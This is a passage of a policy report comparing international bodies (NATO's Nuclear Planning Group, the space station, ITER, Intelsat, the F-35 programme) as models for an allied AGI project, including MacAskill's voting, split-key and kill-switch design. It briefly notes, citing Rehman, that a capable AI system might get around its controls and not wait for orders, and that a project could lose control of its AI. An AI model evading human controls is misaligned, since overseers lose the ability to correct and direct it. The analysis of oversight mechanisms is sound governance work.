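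It is also less clear who would make the decisions. The American government owns the bombs, so its defense secretary can make commitments about them in the Group, but the leading AI models belong to companies. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that a company might even refuse to share a key technology with its own government. An American official could hardly promise the allies a delay that only a company could carry out, unless Washington had first acquired the power to impose one.

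Rehman also doubts that governments would recognise the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, but he expects no equivalent for AI. He adds that nuclear security ultimately depends on controlling people, whereas a capable AI system might itself get around the controls. Ministers could not assume, as they can with a bomb, that the system would do nothing until ordered to act.

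### An AGI planning group at work

The Group's working methods would be easier to copy than its rules on custody. No author appears to have proposed an "AGI planning group" on NATO's model, but suppose the United States and its main allies have set one up, and Washington has the legal power to delay a model's release. An American company finishes training a model in March and wants to release it to the public in June.

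In April the company gives its test results to the American government, which passes a version to the group's staff. Cleared officials from each member country read about what the model can do in areas such as hacking and biology, how well its safeguards stood up to attack, and what went wrong when the company's own employees used it. They also see the release plan, but do not get the weights or training details.

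The staff then compare the results with guidelines that ministers agreed a year earlier. Under one guideline, a model that can break into a typical company's network without help should not go on general release until its safeguards have withstood 1,000 hours of attack by outside testers. The new model can break into such a network, and the testers got past its safeguards after 300 hours.

Ministers meet in May. Germany and Japan want to delay the release until the company has fixed the safeguards. The American representative argues that a delay would help Chinese competitors. They agree on a compromise. Security firms and power grid operators in all the member countries will get the model in June so that they can repair their systems, and the public will get it in August if it passes a new test. If they had failed to agree, Germany could have recorded its objection, and Washington would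 have decided alone.

Germany could still ban the model from government networks or, if German law allowed, from the German market. It could not stop the release in the United States or the company's own use of the model, which began in March, before any allied official had heard of the test results. The company's own use could matter more than the public release if the company was using the model to help design its successor. The guidelines would therefore need to apply from the end of training at the latest and cover later updates.

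The 1969 guidelines dealt with a decision that no president has had to make since, so the allies have never learned whether Washington would follow them. Allied governments in a similar group for AGI would soon find out whether their advice changed anything, because AI companies release new models several times a year. If Washington kept overruling their advice, the group might not last long.

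## The International Space Station and ITER: rights earned by contribution

The partners in the International Space Station have rights in it because each of them supplied part of it, whereas members of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group have their seats because they belong to the alliance. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, works in a similar way to the space station. An ally that wanted a share in an AGI project could cite either project's treaty as a precedent and offer data centres in return.

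### How the partners divide the station

In 1984 President Reagan invited America's "friends and allies" to take part in a space station. The present terms date from January 1998, after Russia had joined, and are set out in the Intergovernmental Agreement (*Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States...*, 1998). Its five partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments that act together through the European Space Agency (ESA). Each partner owns the parts it supplies, pays for them, and keeps legal jurisdiction over them and over its own citizens on board.

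The exact shares are in separate memoranda between NASA and each partner. Under NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), Russia keeps full use of its own research modules, and the other four partners divide the rest by fixed percentages.

| Partner | Power and crew time for research | American laboratory | European laboratory | Japanese laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6 | 97.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
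| Japan | 12.8 | – | – | 51 |
| Europe | 8.3 | – | 51 | – |
| Canada | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Europe gives up almost half of its own laboratory because the laboratory cannot work without American power. Canada has no laboratory, but it gets a small share of everyone else's space in return for supplying the robotic arm that helped assemble the station. The percentages for power and crew time apply only to what is left after the station's upkeep. The four partners divide the common running costs by the same percentages, so Europe pays 8.3 per cent.

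The space station partners try to avoid paying each other in cash. ESA can cover its part of the running costs by flying cargo or lending staff, and it agreed to build two connecting modules for NASA. In an earlier exchange, ESA agreed to supply equipment in return for half of the experiment space in one American rack for two years. A partner can also sell part of its share and keep the money.

### What NASA's lead role allows

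The agreement refers to "genuine partnership" but puts the United States in charge of overall management. NASA sets the safety rules for the whole station, coordinates its operation and chairs the main boards. NASA also decides what to do in an emergency if there is no time to consult the partners or they cannot agree.

The partners hardly need NASA's permission for everyday research. Each submits a plan for its share five years ahead, and the plan is approved automatically if it stays within that share and does not conflict with another partner's plan.

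The partners are supposed to settle larger operating questions by consensus in a Multilateral Coordination Board. If they cannot do so in time, the American chair may decide. This power has three limits. The chair cannot change a partner's rights under the memorandum. A partner that objects can refuse to carry out the decision on its own hardware while consultations continue. And if the disagreement is mainly political, the chair cannot settle it, and the governments have to keep talking. They can go to arbitration only if they agree to.

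On the scale of rights, the partners have guaranteed access, a right to be consulted and a narrow veto that mostly covers their own equipment. Each partner can also block an outside country from using any of the laboratories, since outside use requires consensus. None of them can stop NASA from running the American part of the station as it likes.

### ITER's stronger rights

ITER's members have more formal power than the space station's partners, partly because no member leads the project. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006. The agreement's text appears with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). An independent organisation builds the reactor, and its staff may not take instructions from any government.

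Europe, as the host, bears five elevenths of the construction cost, about 45 per cent. Each of the other six members, including the United States, bears one eleventh, about 9 per cent. Members contribute most of this in kind, supplying components and staff instead of money. The American Institute of Physics reported in 2018 that components make up more than 80 per cent of the estimated cost. Governments like this arrangement because they can spend the money on their own companies, which learn to make the parts. It also makes the project hard to manage, because the ITER Council, where the members meet, cannot reassign a component from one country to another unless the countries concerned agree.

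The Council must be unanimous to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit a new member, so a country that pays one eleventh of the cost can veto any of these decisions. On most other matters, such as the annual budget, the members try to reach consensus and, if they can't, hold a vote weighted by contribution. Decisions on safety and licensing also need Europe's consent.

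Members also share what they learn. If a member invents something during the work, it must let all the others use the invention free of charge in publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them licences for commercial fusion, on terms no worse than it gives anyone else. These licences continue even if a member leaves. The American project office, US ITER, summed up the bargain in the title of a leaflet, *~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science*. The title slightly overstates this, because companies can keep many of the trade secrets they brought to the project, and no member has to transfer technology in breach of its own export controls.

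Europe and Japan both wanted to host ITER, and some of the terms came from bargaining over the site. According to a European Commission paper, Europe promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution justified. It also gave Japanese suppliers some of its own orders, worth about 10 per cent of the construction cost. Allies that agreed to an AGI project in the United States could ask for similar compensation.

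### How reliable the United States has been

The United States helped design ITER but left in the late 1990s after Congress objected to the cost. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and finished a smaller, cheaper design. The United States returned in 2003, before the construction agreement, and got the same share as the other non-European members, so leaving did it little lasting harm.

The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) lists the conditions Congress set when it authorised American participation in 2005. American companies had to make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology parts, and the United States would not pay for cost overruns on parts made elsewhere. The United States also had to have full access to the data and a role in all collective decisions. An ally would want roughly the same terms from an American AGI project.

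American payments have been irregular because they depend on what Congress provides each year. For 2008, Congress refused nearly all of the roughly $160 million the administration had requested. Annual spending was later capped at a level that, according to *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER*, would have kept the United States from meeting its obligations until 2033, ten years after the reactor was then due. Ned Sauthoff, who ran the American project office, estimated that lifting the cap could save as much as $500 million. The ITER Council let the United States postpone its cash payments so that the available money could go to critical components. After another shortfall in 2017, the American office laid off 17 subcontractors.

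One reason for the trouble is that ITER competes with domestic fusion research for funding. It took about 30 per cent of the Energy Department's fusion budget from 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). Marshall (2026) reports in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* that the Trump administration has proposed cutting that budget by about $40 million for 2027.

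Still, the United States has stayed in since 2003. It contributed more than $2.9 billion between 2007 and 2023, and Congress provided another $240 million for 2024. The treaty may have helped keep it in, because members other than Europe could not withdraw for the first ten years, and one that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. But the treaty has no penalty for paying late, so the other members could do little about late payments except wait.

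ITER as a whole is also far behind schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original plan was to finish construction in 2016 at a cost of $10 billion. In 2016 the project moved the completion date to 2025 and added $5.2 billion to the cost. In 2024 it added another $5.2 billion and scheduled full operation for 2039. Late American money was only one cause, along with defective parts and design changes. Replacing the material of the reactor's inner wall alone cost about $1 billion.

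Even these totals may be too low, since each member pays for its own components at its own prices. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion in October 2025. Assembly has gone better recently, and in July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026).

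The American record on the space station is better, though NASA did not deliver everything it promised. The 1998 memorandum lists a module with living quarters for four people, a centrifuge module and a rescue vehicle, all of which NASA later cancelled to save money. The living quarters and the rescue vehicle were meant to allow a crew of seven, and the European, Japanese and Canadian shares of crew time depended on that larger crew. Europe kept its 8.3 per cent share throughout, but had no laboratory in which to use it until February 2008. The laboratory had been due to launch in October 2002 and was delayed partly because NASA grounded its shuttles after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003.

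### An ally with 8 per cent of the compute

Suppose an American AGI project runs on a million advanced chips, and an ally supplies 80,000 of them in a data centre on its own territory. Under a treaty modelled on that of the International Space Station, the ally would receive 8 per cent of the computing time.

The project first sets aside the chips it needs for training and testing, just as the station's partners set aside power for upkeep. If that takes 60 per cent of the chips, 400,000 remain to run finished models. The ally's share is equivalent to 32,000 chips running continuously. If the common running costs are $10 billion a year, the ally owes $800 million, which it could pay partly in electricity or staff.

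The ally can use its 32,000 chips as it chooses, within the treaty's rules. It might run the model in its hospitals, tax office and universities, and sell spare capacity to another member. It does not need Washington's permission for each use, and an American company cannot put other customers ahead of it when demand is high. This is valuable to a government that mainly fears losing access.

But a fixed percentage does not guarantee a fixed amount. If the project's managers decide to use 80 per cent of the chips for training, the ally's 8 per cent share of the rest falls to 16,000 chips, though it still supplies 80,000. An ally would do better to negotiate a minimum number of chips.

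An AGI treaty would also need to specify which model the ally can use. The space station agreement gives partners rights only over the parts listed in its annex, not over later additions. A similar AGI treaty might guarantee the ally time on last year's model while the project kept a much stronger one for itself.

The ally's share gives it very little influence over training. Suppose it thinks the next training run is unsafe and the American chair overrules it. Under the station's rules, it could withhold its own 80,000 chips while the governments talked. If the run would have taken 100 days with all one million chips, it would take about 109 days without the ally's.

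The ally would have no more control over deployment. It could decide how to use the model in its own hospitals, but it could not stop the United States from releasing the model to the public or giving it to the armed forces. Voting by contribution, as in ITER or the satellite organisation Intelsat, would give the ally 8 per cent of the votes, and it would be outvoted whenever the United States and one or two large members agreed.

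Two rules in these agreements could give the ally more say, whatever the size of its contribution. It could ask that decisions on training and release require unanimity, as ITER's total budget does. Or it could ask for the station's rule that the chair may not settle political disputes. A decision to train or release an AGI system would almost always be political, so that rule might protect the ally better than its 8 per cent share. However, the memorandum does not specify who decides whether a dispute is political, and the United States would be unlikely to accept either rule without a way to break a deadlock.

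ITER's rules on inventions would be even harder to obtain. The equivalent for AI would be a permanent licence to use the weights and training methods. The United States accepted such terms for fusion, even with China and Russia as members, when commercial fusion power was decades away. In an AGI project, the most valuable knowledge would be what American export controls were meant to protect, and ITER's treaty makes an exception for export controls.

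### Why hardware protected the partners

The station's partners could rely on their rights largely because they could not easily run it without one another. American solar panels power the European and Japanese laboratories, and Russian engines keep the station in orbit. American astronauts could reach the station only in Russian capsules when the shuttles were grounded after 2003, and again from the shuttles' retirement in 2011 until 2020. The United States and Russia kept running the station together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has committed to the station until at least 2028, and the other partners until 2030, according to Wikipedia's *Politics of the International Space Station*.

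Russia also still takes part in ITER despite European sanctions. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's dilemma over its reliance on Russian expertise and technology. Russia would probably be out of both partnerships by now if they depended on goodwill.

Europe and Japan had less leverage on the station, since it could fly without their laboratories. But NASA could use almost half of each laboratory. If NASA had cut off their power, it would have lost that space and could not have built replacements quickly.

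A data centre is much easier to replace. The 80,000 chips in the example are fewer than OpenAI already runs at Abilene, and any other data centre with similar chips could do the same work. If the ally withdrew, the project would slow down until it bought more chips. If Washington shut the ally out, the ally would keep its building and chips but have no frontier model to run on them.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe an ally's power to disrupt the project. That power would last only until the project found other chips. It would last longer if electricity or building permits were scarce in the United States, or if the ally hosted a third of the project instead of a twelfth.

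An ally with something harder to replace would be in a better position. The Netherlands and Japan, for instance, could ask for rights in exchange for a guaranteed supply of chipmaking machines. But private companies make the machines, so the governments would have to use export controls or contracts to turn that supply into a national contribution.

The United States would probably try to limit any such dependence in advance, as it did with Canada. Because the robotic arm was essential, the 1998 agreement requires Canada, if it withdraws, to ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment. Canada would then have to supply any hardware, drawings, software and spare parts the United States requests, in return for compensation. An ally whose data centre or machines became essential to an AGI project should expect the United States to ask for the same promise.

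## Intelsat and the plan for an AGI project with weighted votes

The allies that joined Intelsat in 1964 had much less to offer than the space station's partners. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and owned the first global network of communications satellites, and the United States was the only member that could launch one. The allies still got votes on the type of satellite, the budget and the main contracts. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that Intelsat is a useful model for AGI because it shared a technology that was both commercial and strategic. MacAskill then based Forethought's 2026 plan for an AGI project on Intelsat.

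### Why Washington wanted partners

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system, and Kennedy announced both in May. Although the United States was behind in the space race, it was ahead in communications satellites, and it hoped to win influence in developing countries by connecting them first.

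If the US government had done nothing, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own satellite system. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. It had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, since most traffic ran between America and Europe. The government preferred satellites in a higher orbit that stay above one point on the equator. Developing countries and troops in the field could reach these with simpler equipment.

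The Defense Department wanted a private owner because it thought legislation would take too long, while the State and Justice Departments wanted a public one. Congress compromised in the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962, which authorised a private company with a public mandate, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). According to COMSAT (1978), the company was formed on 1 February 1963 to set up a global system with organisations from other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half of its shares, and the public held the other half. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

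The US government could make commitments to foreign governments through a single company, COMSAT. No AI company has a mandate like COMSAT's, and the leading ones compete with each other.

### The votes of 1964

The United States kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote per country. It wanted votes weighted by use of the system, which would favour the United States because it made the most international calls. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had already used weighted voting since the end of the Second World War, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*.

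European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc instead. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The governments reached agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the Act.

Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), each member paid a fixed percentage of the cost, which the governments estimated at $200 million, and received the same percentage of the ownership and the votes. COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system under a committee of the larger members.

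The United States began with 61.0 per cent of the votes. Britain had 8.4 per cent, France and West Germany had 6.1 per cent each, and 15 others had between 0.05 and 3.75 per cent each. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, apparently with two digits transposed. The treaty let countries that joined later take up to 17 per cent of the votes, which would shrink every original share in proportion. From 61.0 per cent, the American share could fall no lower than 50.6 per cent, close to the floor of 50.5 that Forethought reports. If it had started at 60.1 per cent, it could have fallen to 49.9, and the United States would have lost its majority.

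The committee tried to act unanimously. When it could not, a simple majority could settle ordinary questions, so COMSAT could win those votes alone. But the committee had a quorum only if members with at least 8.5 votes between them attended alongside the United States.

Fourteen important matters needed more support. They included the type of satellite, the budget, the charges to users, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's pay as manager. To approve one of these, the United States needed allies with at least 12.5 votes between them. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the United States also had to win over some Europeans. The Europeans could block a proposal on their own only if at least seven of them, including all the largest, voted together.

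After 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 for decisions on the choice of satellite and on the budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the system running. The United States could then go ahead with the support of only Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could delay these decisions for two months but could not block them permanently unless one of those three countries sided with them. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

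Besides votes, the allies got a chance at contracts and access to technology. When bids were equal in quality, price and timing, COMSAT had to try to spread the contracts among members in proportion to their shares. Members could also use any invention that came out of the contracts, free of charge, to build and run the satellite system. The treaty made an exception for rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads.

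### How the United States lost its majority

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. From 1965, the United States protected its position by refusing to launch communications satellites for anyone else.

The 1964 terms were temporary. All the negotiators expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position in return for a promise to negotiate again. They hoped to have permanent terms in force by the start of 1970. The talks opened in February 1969, the governments agreed a text in May 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973. Because the old agreement stayed in force until then, the United States kept its majority three years longer than planned.

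Under the new rules in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board, however much their country used the system. The other governors divided any excess equally. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes between them, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes.

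The United States had therefore lost both its majority and its guaranteed veto. With 40 per cent of the vote, it could stop the others from reaching two thirds. But 17 governors on a board of about 20 could still overrule it, so it needed three other governors to withhold their support if it wanted to block a decision. COMSAT had given up managing the system by 1979. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

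### Where the comparison with AGI is weak

The United States gave up its voting majority in Intelsat because it had promised to renegotiate and because it cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. Forethought suggests that the US might also agree to give up a majority in an AGI project later, but acknowledges that it would be less willing if its lead were growing. Europe had its own communications satellite by 1974 and a rocket to launch one by 1979, but if the first AGI helps to design its successors, allies might be much weaker by the time they renegotiate.

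Military use is also harder to separate from civilian use with AGI than it was with satellites. Armed forces built their own satellite networks for secret communications, so Intelsat's members never had to agree on them. An AGI that can run a hospital's records could probably also look for weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that this would make the US less willing to share, and suggest giving only a few close allies access to the technology itself.

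The United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it depends on them for advanced chips and the machines that make them. Hadshar and MacAskill think this dependence would improve the allies' terms but might slow the talks. The 1964 agreement came quickly partly because the Europeans had no alternative.

### MacAskill's design

The central idea of the plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over only a few decisions and leave daily operations to the United States. A small group of democracies would first form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States. Other countries could join afterwards. Five of the nine founders already share intelligence, and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the chip industry.

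Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could also join later, under the name Chinese Taipei.

The members would divide the project's equity as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent | Yes |
| The eight other founders | 15 per cent in total, or about 1.9 per cent each if they split it equally | Yes |
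| Countries in good standing | 10 per cent, half of it split equally between countries and half by population | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23 per cent, sold in stages | Governments only |

The allied founders' shares are small by Intelsat's standards. Britain alone had 8.4 per cent of the votes in 1964, and under MacAskill's plan the eight allies together would have less than twice that. Each would probably still get a seat on the board of governors, which is open to countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment.

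The American majority would be enough to settle most questions. Forethought's draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, for which a simple majority is not enough:

- which company builds the AGI
- limits on the values and rules its developers train into it, for example that it must not be loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
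- whether to refuse a country that wants to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- how to enforce the agreement
- changes to the treaty itself

Members would have to stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, meaning arithmetic operations, though the project could change it. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, would reach that limit in about 116 days. A member could train a larger model only with the project's approval and under inspection, to make sure the model could not do much of the work of AI research. The ban is aimed at models that could speed up AI development, so a large model for designing drugs might well get permission.

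Countries that stayed outside would be in good standing if they kept to the same limit and did not attack members, including by hacking. They would get cheap, restricted access, a share of the profits, and the right to trade in AI products. If 180 countries qualified, each would get about $280 million from the equally divided part of every $1 trillion in profit, plus an amount based on its population. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, and to give them a fair share of resources that AI makes valuable. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI. MacAskill wants outsiders to have enough to lose that they do not steal the model weights or race to build a rival.

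As with Intelsat, the first treaty would be temporary, and permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft does not specify how members would vote on the permanent terms, or what would happen if they failed to agree. If the temporary terms continued, as they did at Intelsat from 1970 to 1973, the United States would have good reason to let the talks drag on.

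MacAskill presents this work as unfinished and does not plan to continue the line of research. He calls his plan "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option but has become more hesitant since he first drafted the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself only moderately fast and that ordinary commercial incentives will make it safe. A summary of a later interview with him, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80,000 Hours, 2026), describes the project mainly as a safer alternative to a purely American one.

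### Who could outvote whom

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, or 66.7 per cent. If votes were cast for all the equity, the United States and the eight other founders would have 67 per cent. Without one average founder, they would have about 65 per cent and would need votes from later members, so on these figures the allies look powerful.

But companies that buy equity get no votes. If they bought all of the open 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, would then hold 67.5 per cent of the votes (52 divided by 77) and could reach two thirds alone.

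| Which equity votes | United States | All nine founders | Could the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52 per cent | 67 per cent | No |
| All except the open 23 per cent | 67.5 per cent | 87 per cent | Yes |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6 per cent | 100 per cent | Yes |

The last row would apply if the countries in good standing received profits but no votes. MacAskill does not settle whether they would vote. He bases votes on equity and limits them to countries, which suggests that these countries would vote, but most of them would be outside the organisation and have no seat on its board.

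Other governments could restore the check by buying some of the open equity. To bring the United States below two thirds of the votes, they would need just over 1 of the 23 percentage points if the countries in good standing voted, and more than 11 if those countries did not. The project would sell this equity in stages, so the United States would probably start with more than two thirds of the votes and fall below that level only later, if at all. The choice of company and the first limits on the AGI's values could come before any of these sales.

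The rule that six of the nine founders must consent is a separate safeguard, since the United States would have to persuade five allies however the votes were distributed. But the rule appears only in the body of MacAskill's note. The draft treaty in his appendix omits it, probably by oversight, and requires only two thirds of the votes. If companies bought the open equity, the treaty as drafted would let the United States choose the AGI's values, release its weights and rewrite the treaty itself without any ally's agreement.

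Allied negotiators would do better to copy the 1964 rule, which counted the votes the United States received from others. Washington could not have made that rule easier to meet by buying more equity or by selling equity to companies without votes. The rule of six founders has the same advantage and is more generous to small countries, since New Zealand's consent would count as much as Japan's.

### Split keys

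If Washington ignored the votes, the allies would have to rely on physical safeguards. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a standard technique, to split the key to the model weights so that any six of the parts would unlock them.

As a smaller example, suppose that three countries share a key, that any two of them can unlock it, and that the key is the number 7. Whoever sets up the system draws a straight line that has a height of 7 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each country one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two countries can draw the line through their points and read off the 7 at *x* = 0. A single country can draw a line from its point to any height at *x* = 0, so it cannot tell which height is the key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that removes any clues a single point might still give.

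To require six countries, the system replaces the straight line with a curve that takes six points to determine. The curve is *y* = *k* + *ax* + *bx*<sup>2</sup> + *cx*<sup>3</sup> + *dx*<sup>4</sup> + *ex*<sup>5</sup>, where *k* is the key. Each of the nine founders gets one point. Five founders together would know no more about the key than one does alone.

The mathematics is sound, but it protects the weights only in storage, and the members must unlock them whenever the model runs. The weights are also unprotected during training, when they change constantly and sit unencrypted on the developer's machines before the founders have anything to lock.

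Chips that decrypt the weights internally and never reveal them to the operator would help. But the allies would have to trust the chips' designers, and the United States would have the machines and plenty of time to look for a flaw. Computing on encrypted data is also possible, but it is far too slow for a frontier model. For now, split keys could protect a finished model that the members had agreed to leave unused, but they would do little to stop the United States from taking over a model in daily use.

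Washington might also object that, under a simple rule of six out of nine, six allies with a copy of the encrypted file could unlock the weights without the United States. The designers could fix this by requiring the American part of the key along with any five others.

### Kill switches

The plan also gives the leaders of the founding countries kill switches for the data centres, which apparently any one leader could use alone. A kill switch does not depend on keeping the weights secret, so it could work even while a model was running. But it would also let a country with less than 2 per cent of the equity shut down a project worth trillions of dollars, by mistake or because someone had hacked or blackmailed its government.

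It is unclear what a switch would do. If it only cut the power, American engineers could disconnect it after seizing a building. If it destroyed the chips, the damage would be harder to undo, but the host country would still have the best chance of disabling the switch beforehand.

MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept kill switches. As a milder alternative, he suggests that each founder own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If Washington broke the agreement, the allies could then take away the half of the project's computing power outside the United States, but the Americans would keep the other half and probably a working copy of the model. The threat would be strongest before AGI, when losing half the chips could end the United States' lead over China.

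### Why the United States might join

MacAskill believes the plan would let the United States entrench its dominance, because it would control most of what the project did and the project would have a near-monopoly on AGI. With no close rival, the project could also slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous point without losing the race.

Allies would also share the cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that sum by selling all its shares except the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing, the United States would pay about $580 billion and the eight other founders about $21 billion each. American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres without allied money, which weakens this argument for including allies. Their money would matter more if a training run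 cost $10 trillion or if investors became less willing to fund AI.

The supply chain is probably the better reason for the United States to accept the plan. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could commit their firms to serve the project first, expand production and stop selling to countries that broke the rules. An international project might also attract foreign researchers, and some Americans, who would not want to help build an AGI under purely American control. The allies could threaten to withhold chips or machines too, though MacAskill thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States.

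MacAskill considers two situations. In the first, American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, so they would care mostly about cost. In the second, they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that decades of progress take a year or so. They would then accept much larger costs, and other countries would make much stronger demands. MacAskill thinks the first situation is more likely to occur, but that an agreement is more likely in the second.

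The first case looks closer to current American policy. The White House Accord relies on voluntary controls at private companies. The US government has not yet required those companies to delay a model, so it is unlikely to ban them from training one outside an international project.

### Bureaucracy and leaks

MacAskill's main worries about the project include bureaucracy and poor decisions. A slow project could fall behind its competitors, and an incompetent one could lose control of its own AI. To avoid this, he proposes keeping the allies out of routine business. This worked for Intelsat, which achieved global coverage less than five years after the 1964 agreement.

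Intelsat chose a type of satellite only occasionally, while AI companies release models several times a year. Deployment is on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so six governments would have to approve every release. They could avoid some of the delay by agreeing on standards in advance and voting only on models that failed to meet them. The project's managers would then decide which models met the standards, and the United States could outvote everyone else on most questions about how the managers made those decisions.

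Leaks are the other worry. Intelsat gave its members the technical information from its contracts, but doing the same in an AGI project would be reckless. MacAskill's plan calls for encrypted model weights and very strong security. He argues that government involvement could make the project harder to steal from than today's AI companies, though he accepts that every additional participant makes security more difficult.

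His own safeguards against the United States add to the problem. For the allies' half of the computing power to be useful, the models would have to run in allied countries, and each data centre there would be another place where a spy could copy unlocked weights. Keeping every data centre in the United States would leave fewer sites to guard, but the allies would then have no chips to withhold if Washington broke the agreement.

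## An allied public-private partnership and open shareholding

MacAskill's plan would place half of the project's computing power in allied countries and give the allies a collective veto. Two other proposals would require fewer concessions from the United States, and companies would keep a central role in both. Under the first, allied governments could join a partnership in which the US government makes the final decisions. Under the second, allied governments, funds and citizens could buy shares in the companies that build AGI.

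### A partnership on the model of the F-35

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" to train frontier models, up to and including AGI. Its members would be the United States and other liberal democracies: Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries such as the Netherlands and France. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out at first, but Belfield would include it from the start because the Taiwanese firm TSMC is so important to chip supply. Companies would also be members, including Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet.

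Belfield argued for sharing costs because they were rising so fast. When he wrote, a frontier training run cost between $10 million and $100 million, and he expected that to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The computing cluster usually costs about ten times as much as the run. At those prices, he argued, even the largest companies would be risking their future on a single project. Under his proposal, allied governments, companies and large investors would all contribute, and the governments would probably borrow their share. As with MacAskill's plan, this argument is weaker now that American companies are spending so heavily without allied money.

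A lead company, with subcontractors from the member countries, would build a cluster and train one model as a pilot. The partnership would have to order its chips a generation ahead because the current generation would already be sold out. If the pilot went well, the members would pay for a larger cluster every year or two. Eventually chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively. Private companies could still legally train frontier models on their own, but they would have to use older chips.

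Members could use the finished model in one of two ways. The partnership could run it centrally and answer requests from users in member countries. Or it could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to inspected power stations. Inspection would be harder with AI, for the same reason that weights are harder to guard than bombs.

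All the clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND, on which only the top two levels protect against a determined hostile state. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level. Going higher would mean intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel and windowless rooms without personal phones. He doubts that companies would accept these measures unless the government required them of their competitors too.

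People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Belfield thinks that CERN, the International Space Station and ITER are poor models because they had little military value and could include rivals. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads contractors from several countries and the United States leads the governments. Partners join at one of three levels depending on how much they pay, and the levels also reflect how much technology they receive, which contracts their firms can bid for and how early they get the aircraft. He puts the initial research at $400 billion, though that is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

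An ally can also lose its place in such a programme. The United States removed Türkiye from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkish firms were making parts for the aircraft.

### Advantages without a vote

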